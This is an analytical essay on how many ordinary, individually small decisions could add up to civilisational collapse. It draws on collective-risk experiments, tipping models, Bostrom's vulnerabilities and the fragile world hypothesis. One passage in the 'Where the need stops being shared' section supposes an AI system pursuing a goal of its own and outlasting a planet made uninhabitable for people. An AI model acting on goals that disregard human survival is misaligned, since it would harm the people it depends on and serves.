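Suppose that each actor also cares about the others, and counts a loss to any one of them as 1% of an equal loss to itself. Each then counts the expected loss from the act as 0.1 units for itself plus about 1 unit for everyone else. The total of 1.1 units exceeds the gain, so everyone refrains. A little altruism is therefore enough, which is encouraging, but it has to be widespread. If only half the actors are altruistic, the other 500 still create about a 4.9% risk of catastrophe, and the altruists are as likely to die as anyone else. If the gain from the act rises to 2 units, even the altruists go ahead.

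Reducing the number of actors helps if each then bears more of the harm. If the thousand merge into ten blocs of a hundred, and a bloc cares about all its members, one member's act does the bloc about 10 units of harm and gains it 1, so the bloc will forbid it. Even blocs of a dozen would be large enough for this. But if ten rulers each control a hundred of the acts, keep the gains and care only about their own survival, each compares a gain of 100 units with an expected harm of about 10 and goes ahead. So small numbers alone aren't enough to support Tom Davidson's expectation that a few dozen leaders would not compete until they ruined themselves. The leaders would also have to make an agreement and hold one another to it, though that is easier for ten people than for a thousand.

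A known threshold changes the problem more. Suppose the acts are harmless until 900 actors have done them, and the 901st brings certain catastrophe. Once 900 have acted and everyone knows it, nobody wants to be next, because the next actor would gain 1 unit and lose 1,000. In this case the shared-need argument is right, and the need to survive protects people. Catastrophe can still happen, because an actor who expects all the others to go ahead cannot save itself by holding back, and may as well take its unit too. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each actor wants to do its part if it trusts enough of the others to do theirs.

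*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* applies this reasoning to large emitters. If warming above 2°C would be catastrophic, and the world could not stay below that limit without emissions cuts by China and the United States, each country would have a selfish reason to cut, provided it was confident that enough others would too.

Uncertainty about the threshold brings the original problem back. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a threshold exists, and if it does, it is equally likely to be at any act from the first to the thousandth. Each act then adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, as before, and every actor again gains by going ahead.

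### Laboratory tests

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. Students in groups of six each received €40, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability they knew in advance. Five of ten groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

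Whether it made sense to miss the target depended on the risk. A fair share was €20, which left a player with €20 if the group succeeded. At a 10% risk, a player in a group that gave nothing could expect to keep €36, so missing the target was sensible. At 50%, a player could expect to keep €20 whether the group gave nothing or everyone gave a fair share. At 90%, a player in a group that gave nothing could expect to keep only €4, yet half the groups still missed the target, even though every member wanted to keep their money.

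In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much it matters whether people know where the danger begins. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten and did not tell them that the game was about climate. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. Unless the group bought enough chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of how much they would contribute.

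When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. The other two failed because one player in each gave far less than promised. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it. Cooperation collapsed when Barrett and Dannenberg made the threshold uncertain, somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. In the twenty groups that did not know the threshold, catastrophe was certain in sixteen and at least 80% likely in the other four. Those four also lost when a spinning wheel decided their outcome.

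If the threshold is known to be 150, a player who buys one chip too few saves €0.95 but makes every player, including themselves, lose €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth only €0.15 to the player who buys it. In general, a chip is worth €15 divided by the width of the uncertain range, so a player should gain from buying it only if that range is narrower than about 16 chips.

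In a second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for that dividing line by testing 500 students under five conditions.

| Where the threshold lay | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
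| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The change occurs where the theory predicts, between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. The results for the first and last conditions match those of the 2012 paper so closely that they may come from the same groups, so it would be unwise to count them as separate confirmation. The middle rows are the new evidence, and they are discouraging because scientists can rarely locate a tipping point in nature to within a few per cent.

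People do better than selfish calculation predicts, though. On the wrong side of the dividing line, the theory predicts that players will buy no chips, but groups facing an uncertain threshold in the 2012 game bought 77 on average, with many players buying only their ten cheap ones. Talking can also help. In a 2020 experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups had better results when members could tell one another how they felt about the game's prospects, although committed free riders ignored what the others said.

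Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning halfway through the game could help groups reach the threshold, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They used Milinski's format with 240 people in Australia, who played in groups of six with $40 each. Groups that fell short lost 90% of their remaining money. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% of groups gave $120 or more. Other groups began with the same uncertainty but learned in the sixth round that the threshold lay between $108 and $132, and 70% of them gave at least $120. The warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% is not statistically significant. A vaguer warning, which put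 the threshold between $84 and $156, had little effect.

Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten paid the $132 that would have removed the danger completely, which came to $22 per player. Hurlstone and colleagues also report that in earlier research, people cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was none. Fear of a threshold whose location is uncertain therefore helps somewhat, but in most of these games it was not enough.

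### What games played for small sums cannot show

Nobody in these experiments stood to lose more than about €40, so we cannot tell from them how people would act if their lives or their children's lives depended on the result. In theory, though, multiplying every payment in Barrett and Dannenberg's game by a million would leave the dividing line at about 16 chips. Higher stakes would make restraint more attractive only if the loss grew faster than the sacrifice needed to prevent it. That may well happen in reality, since few routine sacrifices come close to the value of a life. But in a world of billions, each person also has far less influence on the outcome than one player in a group of ten.

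The players knew the odds, had equal stakes and learned the outcome at the end of the session. Governments argue about whether a threshold exists, and a minister who shows restraint may lose office long before anyone benefits. But governments can negotiate for years, inspect one another and punish cheats, which the players could not do. The players were also donating, by buying chips, rather than refraining from harm. Bostrom suggests that people may give up considerably more to avoid contributing to a global harm than to contribute to a global good. If so, donation games overstate how selfish people would be when deciding whether to, say, release a poison.

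Another difference is that people can learn from a failed game. The economist Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski's experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed could learn and do better if they played again. People do learn from collapsed fisheries and failed banks, but they cannot learn from their own extinction. The games show only that people who all stand to lose, and know it, can still fail to prevent the loss, and that their success depends heavily on whether they know where the danger begins. The failure rates in the games are not a forecast for civilisation.

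### Bostrom's type-2b vulnerability

Bostrom calls the general problem a "type-2b" vulnerability. A civilisation has one if, at some level of technology, "a great many actors face incentives to take some slightly damaging action" and the combined effect devastates the civilisation. No single actor is dangerous, and ordinary motives such as money, status and convenience are enough. The battery-powered bomb, by contrast, leads to disaster only if somebody has very unusual motives. In a "type-2a" vulnerability, a few powerful actors could each cause devastation alone and have a reason to do so, for example because whoever launches a nuclear strike first would win.

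His example is a world with worse global warming than ours. The same emissions might have heated the planet by 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Fossil fuels might have been cheaper and clean energy harder to develop, or the gases might have built up for decades without noticeable harm before temperatures rose sharply. He admits that human civilisation probably could not have arisen on a planet so sensitive to carbon dioxide, because the much higher levels in the distant past would presumably have disrupted the evolution of complex life. So he suggests a more plausible version in which industry had found far more uses for chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer and also trap heat, and their effect on the climate had been dramatic but delayed. People in that world would have wanted to live as much as we do, but chemical facts that nobody chose would still have put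 them in danger.

Bostrom imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it some fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's people take it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of them, judging partly by how little most people give to global charity. Suppose a great moral awakening doubled the saving needed to tempt them from 1% to 2%. That would prevent disaster only if the action saved people between 1% and 2% of their income, because a larger saving would still tempt half of them. The thousand-actor example showed the same limit on altruism, which holds however sincerely people want to survive.

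Bostrom leaves open whether technology will ever make any of his kinds of devastation possible, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it won't. He defines devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, which is a lower standard than existential catastrophe. Humanity might still recover from a type-2b disaster that only just met this standard. The argument also needs its fourth and fifth steps to reach the catastrophes discussed here.

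### Where the need stops being shared

The discussion so far has assumed that every actor needs the same world for the same length of time, but many do not. Bostrom remarks that if devastation were unavoidable, many people would prefer it to come later, when they and their loved ones might no longer be alive. In the thousand-actor example, if the catastrophe would come in fifty years and the actors discount the future by 3% a year, they value survival then at about 228 units instead of 1,000. Each actor's own expected loss from the act falls from 0.1 units to about 0.02. With concern for other people included, the total falls from 1.1 units to 0.25, so the small amount of altruism that had stopped everyone is no longer enough.

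People may also hope to escape. Someone who expects to have a 90% chance of surviving in a private refuge counts only a tenth of the danger, even if that expectation is mistaken. After a few years, the owner of a well-stocked shelter would still need medicines and spare parts that other people used to make. Governments can make the same mistake. Bostrom notes that Cold War planners largely ignored the possibility of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and crops fail. A country that struck first and was never hit might still have lost its own crops.

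Machines have different needs from ours. A computer needs electricity, cooling and replacement parts, but no food, and oxygen and moisture slowly corrode it. An AI system that pursued a goal of its own could in principle continue on a planet where nobody could breathe. For now, machines depend on people to mine, build and repair, so anyone who wants to keep them running needs living workers. That dependence would weaken if robots took over these jobs. A company that traded only with other automated companies could then deplete the resources people live on and still keep its customers.

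Rulers' interests could diverge from their subjects' in the same way. Bostrom points out that a leader who killed much of the population today would provoke a revolt and wreck the economy, and that an AI police force and robot workers could remove both deterrents. But he expects that in many such futures the leader would also have less to gain from killing, because the police could keep order without it and a richer economy could support everyone with a smaller share of its income. This is less reassuring about neglect than about massacres, since a ruler who doesn't need the people may let their farmland or water deteriorate without wishing them any harm.

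### A common interest on which to build agreements

Every actor who needs a habitable world would be better off under an agreement that prevented joint destruction, whereas in many political conflicts one side can get what it wants only if the other goes without. In the thousand-actor example, each actor would gain about 94 units from a rule that stopped everybody, including itself. The rule could be mild, because an actor goes ahead for an expected gain of only 0.9 units, and a reliable penalty of 1 unit would be enough to stop it.

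Countries have made agreements of this kind. Barrett and Dannenberg credit the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, to its restrictions on trade with countries that stayed outside. Countries that expected others to join wanted to join too, once they stood to lose more from the restrictions than they saved by making the banned chemicals. A treaty on pollution from ships worked by setting a technical standard for oil tankers, which became more worthwhile for each country as more of the others adopted it. In both cases the negotiators gave countries a reason for restraint that was nearer and more certain than the danger.

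An agreement does not have to cover the whole world at once. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recommended a "polycentric" approach to shared resources, with many groups acting at different scales. A 2022 study, *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, tested the idea with student volunteers in a version of Milinski's game and found that it worked better than relying on global cooperation alone.

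Starting a treaty is still difficult. Bostrom observes that even a state that could perfectly enforce any environmental rule within its borders would have to persuade enough other states to adopt the same rule. Each state may want an agreement but prefer that others bear most of the burden. But they are bargaining over how to divide a gain, which is easier than reaching agreement would be if some of them wanted the catastrophe.

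## How small harms add up to irreversible loss

In the example of the thousand actors, each act added the same 0.01 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, whatever the other actors did. Most real harms combine less simply. Some accumulate, like carbon dioxide in the air, while others each carry a small, separate chance of disaster. A harm can also leave people less able to withstand the next shock, or start a failure that spreads from one system to another. How harms combine affects how much warning people get and whether they can undo the damage.

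### Four ways that harms combine

Harms add up whenever something harmful enters a system faster than it leaves. Suppose a lake breaks down 100 kilograms of a pollutant a year, and sixty farms each let 2 kilograms run into it. The lake gains 20 kilograms a year, so if its fish die once it holds 1,000 kilograms, they have fifty years left. If one farm stopped polluting, the fish would last only a few years longer, but if ten stopped, the build-up would end. This simple kind of build-up is fairly easy to halt, as long as somebody measures the pollutant and the lake keeps breaking it down.

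People may come to depend on something harmful while the harm builds up. Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps*, an online guide to a 2023 study led by Peter Søgaard Jørgensen of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, gives antibiotics as an example. After the discovery of penicillin in 1928, hospitals, surgeons and livestock farmers came to rely on a steady supply of new drugs, while resistant bacteria spread between countries faster than anyone could track them. A doctor who writes one more prescription adds very little to resistance and may save a patient.

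With repeated small chances, nothing builds up in the meantime. A laboratory that has gone thirty years without a leak is no more likely to have one next year, and its good record has not made it any safer either. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, applies the same reasoning to a system that needs every one of its parts. If the parts fail independently, and part *i* fails in a given year with probability Fᵢ, the whole system fails with probability

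1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

If each part has a 1% chance of failing each year, and the system fails when any part does, a system with three parts has about a 3% chance of failing each year, and one with fifty parts has almost a 40% chance. Giving each of the fifty parts an equally reliable backup would reduce this to about 0.5%, but only if a part and its backup never fail for the same reason.

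Small harms can also make people more vulnerable to an unrelated shock. A hospital that closes a few spare beds every year saves money and treats its patients as well as before, so nobody notices the loss until an epidemic arrives that the hospital could once have handled.

In a cascade, one failure causes another. Kasirzadeh's examples include a small trading error that sets off a chain of automated responses in financial markets, and a power station whose failure spreads through a grid. A cascade can also work through beliefs, as in Jedlička's example of a bank run, where customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail, even if its finances were sound. Connections also protect people, since a region that can import food will survive a bad harvest at home, but depending on imports means the region may go hungry when a port closes on another continent.

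### Boring apocalypses

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) argues that research on existential risk focuses too narrowly on hazards big enough to kill everyone. Liu, Lauta and Maas use the term "boring apocalypses" for slower catastrophes that emerge from many social, cultural and natural processes, most of which would not look like global threats on their own. They think these may be the more persistent problem. Preventing a nuclear war would achieve little, they say, if civilisation fell to social strife or the collapse of ecosystems a few decades later.

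Liu and colleagues adapt a formula from the study of disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The hazard is the outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do harm, such as buildings that collapse when the ground shakes. Exposure is how much the two come into contact, which here depends on how many of those buildings are in an earthquake zone.

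On Liu and colleagues' account, if human systems are weak and exposed enough, a minor event could start a collapse that ends in existential catastrophe, and so could many minor events that nobody notices. Some event is still necessary, because a vulnerability causes no harm without a hazard. They also allow for a few hazards so large that they could cause a catastrophe almost regardless of vulnerability and exposure, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable.

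An invented example shows how much vulnerability can matter. Suppose a severe new crop disease has a 1% chance of appearing in any year, and the whole world is exposed to it. At first, civilisation has a 1% chance of collapsing if the disease appears, so the risk of collapse is 0.01% a year. But every year farmers give up a few more local varieties and governments sell some of their grain reserves, and the chance of collapse if the disease appears grows by 10% of its current value. After 40 years that chance is 1% × 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45%, and the yearly risk of collapse is about 0.45%, although the disease is no more likely to appear. The total risk over the 40 years is between 4% and 5%, compared with 0.4% if vulnerability had stayed the same. About half of that 4% to 5% falls in the last seven years.

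People living through those 40 years would probably not notice the risk growing. There is about a 67% chance that the disease never appears in that time, which would leave the world's safety record as good as it was at the start. If a government then halved the chance of the disease appearing, the yearly risk would fall to about 0.23%. If farmers and governments had instead stopped cutting their reserves after twenty years, it would be under 0.07%. The growth rate is made up, and nobody has measured the equivalent for a real civilisation. It also could not continue for long, since the chance of collapse if the disease appeared would pass 100% in year 49.

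The formula is hard to apply for the same reason. Liu and colleagues propose no units for vulnerability or exposure, and one often changes with the other. For example, a country that begins to import food becomes less vulnerable to its own droughts but more exposed to droughts in other countries. Multiplying the three terms is a useful way to think about risk, but it cannot yet produce an estimate.

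They distinguish four kinds of vulnerability by how people come to have it. Ontological vulnerability is part of being human. People need an almost uninterrupted supply of food, water and air, and no law can change that. Passive vulnerability comes from failing to act, as when nobody builds a defence against asteroids although the technology exists. Active vulnerability is a by-product of what people do. Centralised, standardised power grids are vulnerable to solar storms, and growing the same few staple crops everywhere exposes the world's food supply to an engineered disease. Intended vulnerability is a weakness somebody maintains on purpose. An intelligence service may keep quiet about a flaw in widely used software so that it can attack a rival's computers later. Keeping nuclear missiles on hair-trigger alert is another example.

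People can create a vulnerability on purpose without intending the catastrophe that results. An official who conceals a software flaw to gain access to a rival's computers does not want civilisation to collapse. Active vulnerability matters most to the argument about ordinary decisions because it arises from normal business. Liu and colleagues attribute much of it to competition and the search for efficiency, which spread the same solutions around the world. They compare it to negligence in law, though many of the people responsible could not have foreseen the combined effect of their choices.

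Exposure can also be deliberate. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US government spent billions rebuilding the city and gave residents incentives to return, knowing that it would remain unsafe even with better defences. Liu and colleagues use New Orleans, Tehran and San Francisco to show that people sometimes put culture, history or money before survival. They don't criticise people for living in these cities.

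### Tipping and hysteresis

In the crop-disease example, vulnerability at least grew smoothly. Some systems hardly respond to pressure for a long time, then change abruptly, and do not change back when the pressure eases. Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues (2021), in *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements*, use a standard equation for this behaviour:

dx/dt = r + x − x³.

Here *x* is the state of the system, with a high *x* meaning that it is working well, *r* stands for outside conditions, and dx/dt is the rate at which the state changes. The state stays put when the right-hand side is zero. If *r* is 0, this happens when *x* is 1, 0 or −1. After a small push, a system at 1 or −1 returns to where it was, but a system at 0 moves towards 1 if pushed up and towards −1 if pushed down, so 0 is the boundary between the two stable states.

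Suppose the system starts in the upper valley and conditions slowly worsen. The table shows where it settles, both as conditions worsen and if they improve again after it has collapsed.

| Conditions (r) | State before any collapse (x) | State after a collapse (x) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 (recovered) |
| +0.38 | 1.15 | −0.63 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | −1.13 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | −1.15 |
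| −0.39 | collapses to −1.16 | −1.16 |

As *r* falls from 0 to −0.38, the system loses 0.37 units. When *r* falls by another 0.01, it loses almost 1.8 more. The threshold is −√(4/27), or about −0.385, where the upper valley meets the ridge at about 0.58. The system then drops to about −1.15, the only resting place left. Restoring *r* to −0.38, or even to 0, does not bring it back, because the lower valley still exists at those values. The system recovers only if *r* rises above +0.385. Scientists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

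Because of the ridge, gradual erosion can also make a system vulnerable to a shock it would once have survived. When *r* is 0, a shock that suddenly lowers *x* by 0.5 takes the state from 1 to 0.5, which is above the ridge at 0, so the system recovers. When *r* is −0.3, the same shock takes the state from 0.79 to 0.29, which is below the ridge, now at 0.34, so the system collapses.

Tipping can also spread. In *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (2019), one element's state is part of the conditions affecting the next. If a fifth of the first element's state counts towards the second's conditions, a drop in the first from 0.58 to −1.15 worsens the second's conditions by about 0.35, which would tip it even if its *r* had been a fairly comfortable −0.1. *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?* (2021) describes several patterns that two linked elements can follow, depending on the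 second's existing conditions. In simulations of larger networks, Kohler and colleagues found that disturbing one element could be enough to tip all the others. But they began with every element balanced on its ridge, so their result applies to networks that are already close to tipping.

The equation shows that steady pressure can have a sudden effect that is hard to undo, so a long record of mild losses does not prove that people are safe. It does not show that societies behave this way. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020) applies the equation to the climate and notes its use in work on policy and the economy. But nobody knows how to measure *x* or *r* for a civilisation, or whether a civilisation has a threshold at all. In this example, *r* also keeps falling whatever happens to *x*, whereas people who saw things getting worse might respond.

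In the equation, the system always recovers if conditions become good enough, so hysteresis doesn't make a loss permanent either. A collapse would be irreversible only if people could no longer create those conditions, perhaps because it had destroyed the skills, tools or resources they would need.

### The perfect storm MISTER

Kasirzadeh combines cascades and tipping in her four-stage account of how AI could bring about a collapse. It begins with a perturbation, such as a bug in one AI model. The effects then propagate to other systems that depend on that model. In the compounding stage, the errors grow because one system builds on another's faulty output or because the effects loop back to where they started. Finally, in the transition stage, a small further disturbance abruptly changes the whole network.

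She applies this scheme to economies, politics and armed forces, and expects each to affect the others. In one of her political examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, until democratic institutions weaken.

Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments have tried a universal basic income, but it falls short, partly because companies resist the taxes needed to pay for it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into a Western bloc and a bloc centred on China.

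Then a cyberattack hits power grids across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order easily, and AI errors that were once minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments struggling with crises at home cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh does not separate the everyday decisions in this story from the acts of people who mean harm, but the two can be roughly sorted as follows.

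| Part of the scenario | Ordinary decisions | Malicious acts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Companies build AI assistants into systems that recommend news and products | Propagandists spread deepfakes and messages tailored to each person |
| Insecurity | Households buy mirrors and refrigerators that connect to the internet | Criminals take over the devices and attack infrastructure; laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens |
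| Surveillance and trust | Governments add one monitoring programme after another | Governments spy on their political opponents |
| Economy | Companies automate jobs, trade by algorithm and resist taxes | Rival blocs use automated sanctions and blockades as weapons |
| Rights | Organisations collect personal data as a matter of routine | Authorities single out groups for unjustified scrutiny |
| Final trigger | None | Attackers black out three continents |

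Some of these entries could go in either column, since a government may expand surveillance to catch criminals, silence critics, or both. But ordinary decisions clearly account for much of the weakness, while malicious acts are the trigger and cause much of the distrust. Without any malicious acts, the world of 2040 would still have mass unemployment, extreme inequality and markets that automated traders could crash.

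Without an attacker, the catastrophe would need another trigger, such as a blackout caused by a faulty update to software that many power grids share. But companies in the scenario have to maintain separate systems and standards for each bloc, so one mistake would be less likely to reach all the grids at once. People would also face less disinformation during the emergency, which would give them a better chance of restoring order. The scenario is therefore less convincing as an illustration of how ordinary decisions could end civilisation on their own than of how they could make an attack far deadlier.

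Kasirzadeh says that recovery would be extremely challenging and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility. But she does not explain the last step of the argument, which is why the survivors could not repair the power grids ten or fifty years later.

### The fragile world hypothesis

Bostrom compared technological progress to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim thinks that civilisation could collapse even if nobody attacks it or draws a black ball, because useful technologies come to depend on one another. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

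He uses farming to show how dependence grows. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours if one of these failed. A modern farm may rely on satellites to position its machinery, on imported computer chips, and on distant servers that calculate how much to water the crops. A dairy farmer who loses access to inventory software may not know what feed is in stock or what to order, and could become unable to feed the cows. An expert on food and water security similarly says in *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, that farmers who rely too heavily on any one technique become less resilient, and that a variety of crops and methods protects them.

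Manheim says that the hypothesis would be wrong if any of three assumptions were false. The first is that new technology will keep increasing efficiency by reducing resilience in at least one critical system, such as farming or transport. The second is that economic growth will not create enough abundance to make spare capacity cheap. The third is that weaknesses will stay hard enough to find that some failures come as a surprise. For failures to end in a general collapse, people must also be unable to return to simpler technology, and their systems must become too complex for them to maintain or replace before any failure warns them. Finally, the systems must either bring one another down or share a weak point.

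Some evidence supports each of these. Going back is hard because people scrap old machinery and the workers who knew how to use it retire. Carmakers discovered a shared weak point when the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut a pigment factory. They had bought metallic paint from several suppliers to protect themselves against shortages, but all of those suppliers depended on that factory. Manheim also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, in which 12% to 13% of the firms' direct suppliers relied on the same companies further up the chain.

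He adds that moderate spending on safety can make the eventual failure worse. Frequent breakdowns show people where a system is weak and discourage them from relying on it too much. If a company spends enough to make breakdowns rare but not enough to prevent them, more and more businesses come to rely on its service, and they all suffer when it fails.

Manheim argues that even the internet, an apparent counterexample, has less protection against faults its engineers didn't expect. Computer networks keep working when individual machines fail because they were designed to survive expected faults. He contrasts this with an ecosystem, where several species often do the same job. An engineer's backup is usually a copy of the original, so whatever disables one may well disable the other.

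The hypothesis is weaker than it sounds because it describes what happens if development continues indefinitely. Even a constant risk of 0.01% a year makes collapse almost certain eventually, but the cumulative risk would take about 6,900 years to reach 50%. In practice, the danger depends on whether fragility grows faster than people reduce it, and Manheim estimates neither rate. He thinks the danger in farming is probably not yet critical. The pigment factory is good evidence that companies across whole industries can share a weak point without knowing it, but a shortage of car paint is far less severe than the collapse of civilisation.

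### Do small shocks make societies stronger?

The harms described so far each leave people weaker, but people often emerge from a crisis better prepared for the next one. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in 154 population declines across 16 regions, going back 30,000 years. They estimated population changes from the number of archaeological finds radiocarbon-dated to each period. Where declines had been more frequent, later ones tended to be shallower and populations tended to recover faster. Only about a third of the declines cut activity by more than half.

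This is substantial evidence against the idea that harm simply accumulates, but the recoveries were slow. The median decline lasted 98 years, and 86% of the declines ended with activity still below its starting level. Peoples who lived by farming and herding, which now feed almost everyone, suffered declines more often than the others.

Frequent declines may also partly be a sign of resilience rather than its source, because a population that died out in its first crisis could not have more. And the dated finds do not show whether survivors' descendants or newcomers from elsewhere repopulated a region, which matters because no newcomers could arrive after a global collapse.

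Adapting to small shocks can make people more vulnerable to other dangers. Riris and colleagues mention the Norse settlers of Greenland, who came to rely on a narrow diet of seafood. This protected them when crops failed but left them more vulnerable to the long cooling of the North Atlantic.

According to *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance*, forests disturbed more often in the past grow back faster, but much of the damage people do today, over short periods, is unlike past natural disturbances. Other researchers have found that recovery slows as disturbance increases, and they interpret this as a sign that an ecosystem is losing its resilience.

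The tipping equation helps reconcile these findings. A bad harvest is like a sudden fall in *x*. If the society stays above the ridge, it recovers, and people may respond by building granaries, which raises *r*. A government that quietly sells its grain reserves lowers *r* without causing a sudden loss that people would notice. Small shocks therefore make a society safer only if people's responses to them raise *r* by more than it erodes between shocks.

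In the crop-disease example, vulnerability grew by 10% each year, or 61% every five years. Suppose a minor outbreak occurs every five years, and people respond to each one by cutting their vulnerability by 30%. Vulnerability still grows, but after 40 years the chance that the severe disease would cause a collapse is about 2.6% instead of 45%. If people cut their vulnerability by 38% each time, it would hardly grow at all. So even imperfect learning could prevent most of the danger, provided that people learn something useful about the severe disease from the minor outbreaks.

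Harms can also cancel out, as when a recession reduces pollution. If a thousand decisions each move a society one unit towards or away from danger at random, it will probably end up within about 30 units of where it began. If 55% of the decisions move it towards danger, the expected result is 100 units closer to danger. So random harms mostly cancel, but even a slight common tendency makes them accumulate. Cost-cutting is one such tendency, since it gives thousands of companies the same reason to reduce their spare capacity.

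Globaia examined how fourteen global problems, such as overconsumption, short-term thinking and the spread of disease, affect one another, and reports that 93% of the interactions between pairs make matters worse. The researchers were looking for self-reinforcing problems, so their list is a poor guide to how often harms cancel out in general. The percentage also weights weak and strong interactions equally. A single effective response, such as a government's decision to rebuild its food reserves, could outweigh many weak interactions that make things worse.

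## Why harmful routine decisions continue

People often put off reversing harmful decisions for years, even when they can reverse them and have been warned of the danger. A government may delay replacing grain reserves it has sold, for example, or a hospital may delay reopening its spare beds. Competition is one reason, because rivals overtake anyone who acts more cautiously. Large organisations also divide their work so finely that nobody is responsible for the combined result, and people get used to changes that happen slowly enough. These causes often occur together, but they call for different remedies. A company under pressure from rivals may understand the harm it is doing and feel unable to stop, while an office that handles one step may be unaware of the harm.

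### Competition and the walk to a restaurant

In the thousand-actor example, each actor went ahead because it benefited from doing so. When actors compete, one who refuses may also lose its place to one who doesn't. The AI researcher Andrew Critch's general term for this is a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends toward the same result whichever actors carry out its steps. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* illustrates the idea with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up, so the process is robust. The people in front choose the route, but different people may be in front at different times, so the process is also agent-agnostic.

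Critch says it is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to stay away. He thinks that, similarly, shutting down one dangerous AI system or company might be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete, and might achieve less. A process this robust needs something that keeps correcting it. The group stays on course because its members want to eat together. In a market, a company that pays for safety while its rivals don't may lose customers and investors, whatever its directors believe. Critch describes the same pressure on AI companies' safety standards, and in his stories of an automated economy, countries with strict rules must loosen them or fall behind.

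Careless companies can replace careful ones without anyone changing their mind. In an invented example, nine-tenths of an industry pays for a safety measure and grows by 5% a year, while the other tenth skips it and grows by 15%. The careless companies have half the market after about 24 years and 91% after 50. If a regulator closes them all at the start, but a newcomer with 1% of the market copies their methods, careless companies take about 50 years to reach half the market. Acting against particular companies therefore delays the replacement. To stop it, the regulator would have to remove the difference in growth, for instance by making every company pay for the measure.

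Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe made a related point in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). People usually attribute harm from a technology either to misuse by someone malicious or to an accident in which it does something its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, in which a technology changes people's situation in a way that leads reasonable people to make dangerous choices. If AI made it easier to find and destroy hidden nuclear missiles, for example, leaders in a crisis might feel that they had to fire first or lose their weapons. This could happen even if every system worked as intended and nobody misused it. Critch considers this idea fairly close to his own, but says that Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to the feedback that keeps such a situation going. Because of that feedback, replacing the people who make the choices might not help.

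Competition does not always lower standards. Critch acknowledges policy research that found past examples of races to the top and to the middle. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, so an airline that skimped on maintenance could lose more than it saved. But competition protects people in this way only when customers can see the danger and would suffer from it themselves. The same passengers have much less reason to care which airline emits the least carbon dioxide.

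### When nobody answers for the whole

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested the effect of divided responsibility by having students talk over an intercom, then playing them a recording of another participant apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. But if five people each independently have a 31% chance of acting, there is still about an 84% chance that at least one of them will. Divided responsibility is more dangerous when one person's action is not enough, or when each person sees such a small part of the problem that nobody recognises an emergency.

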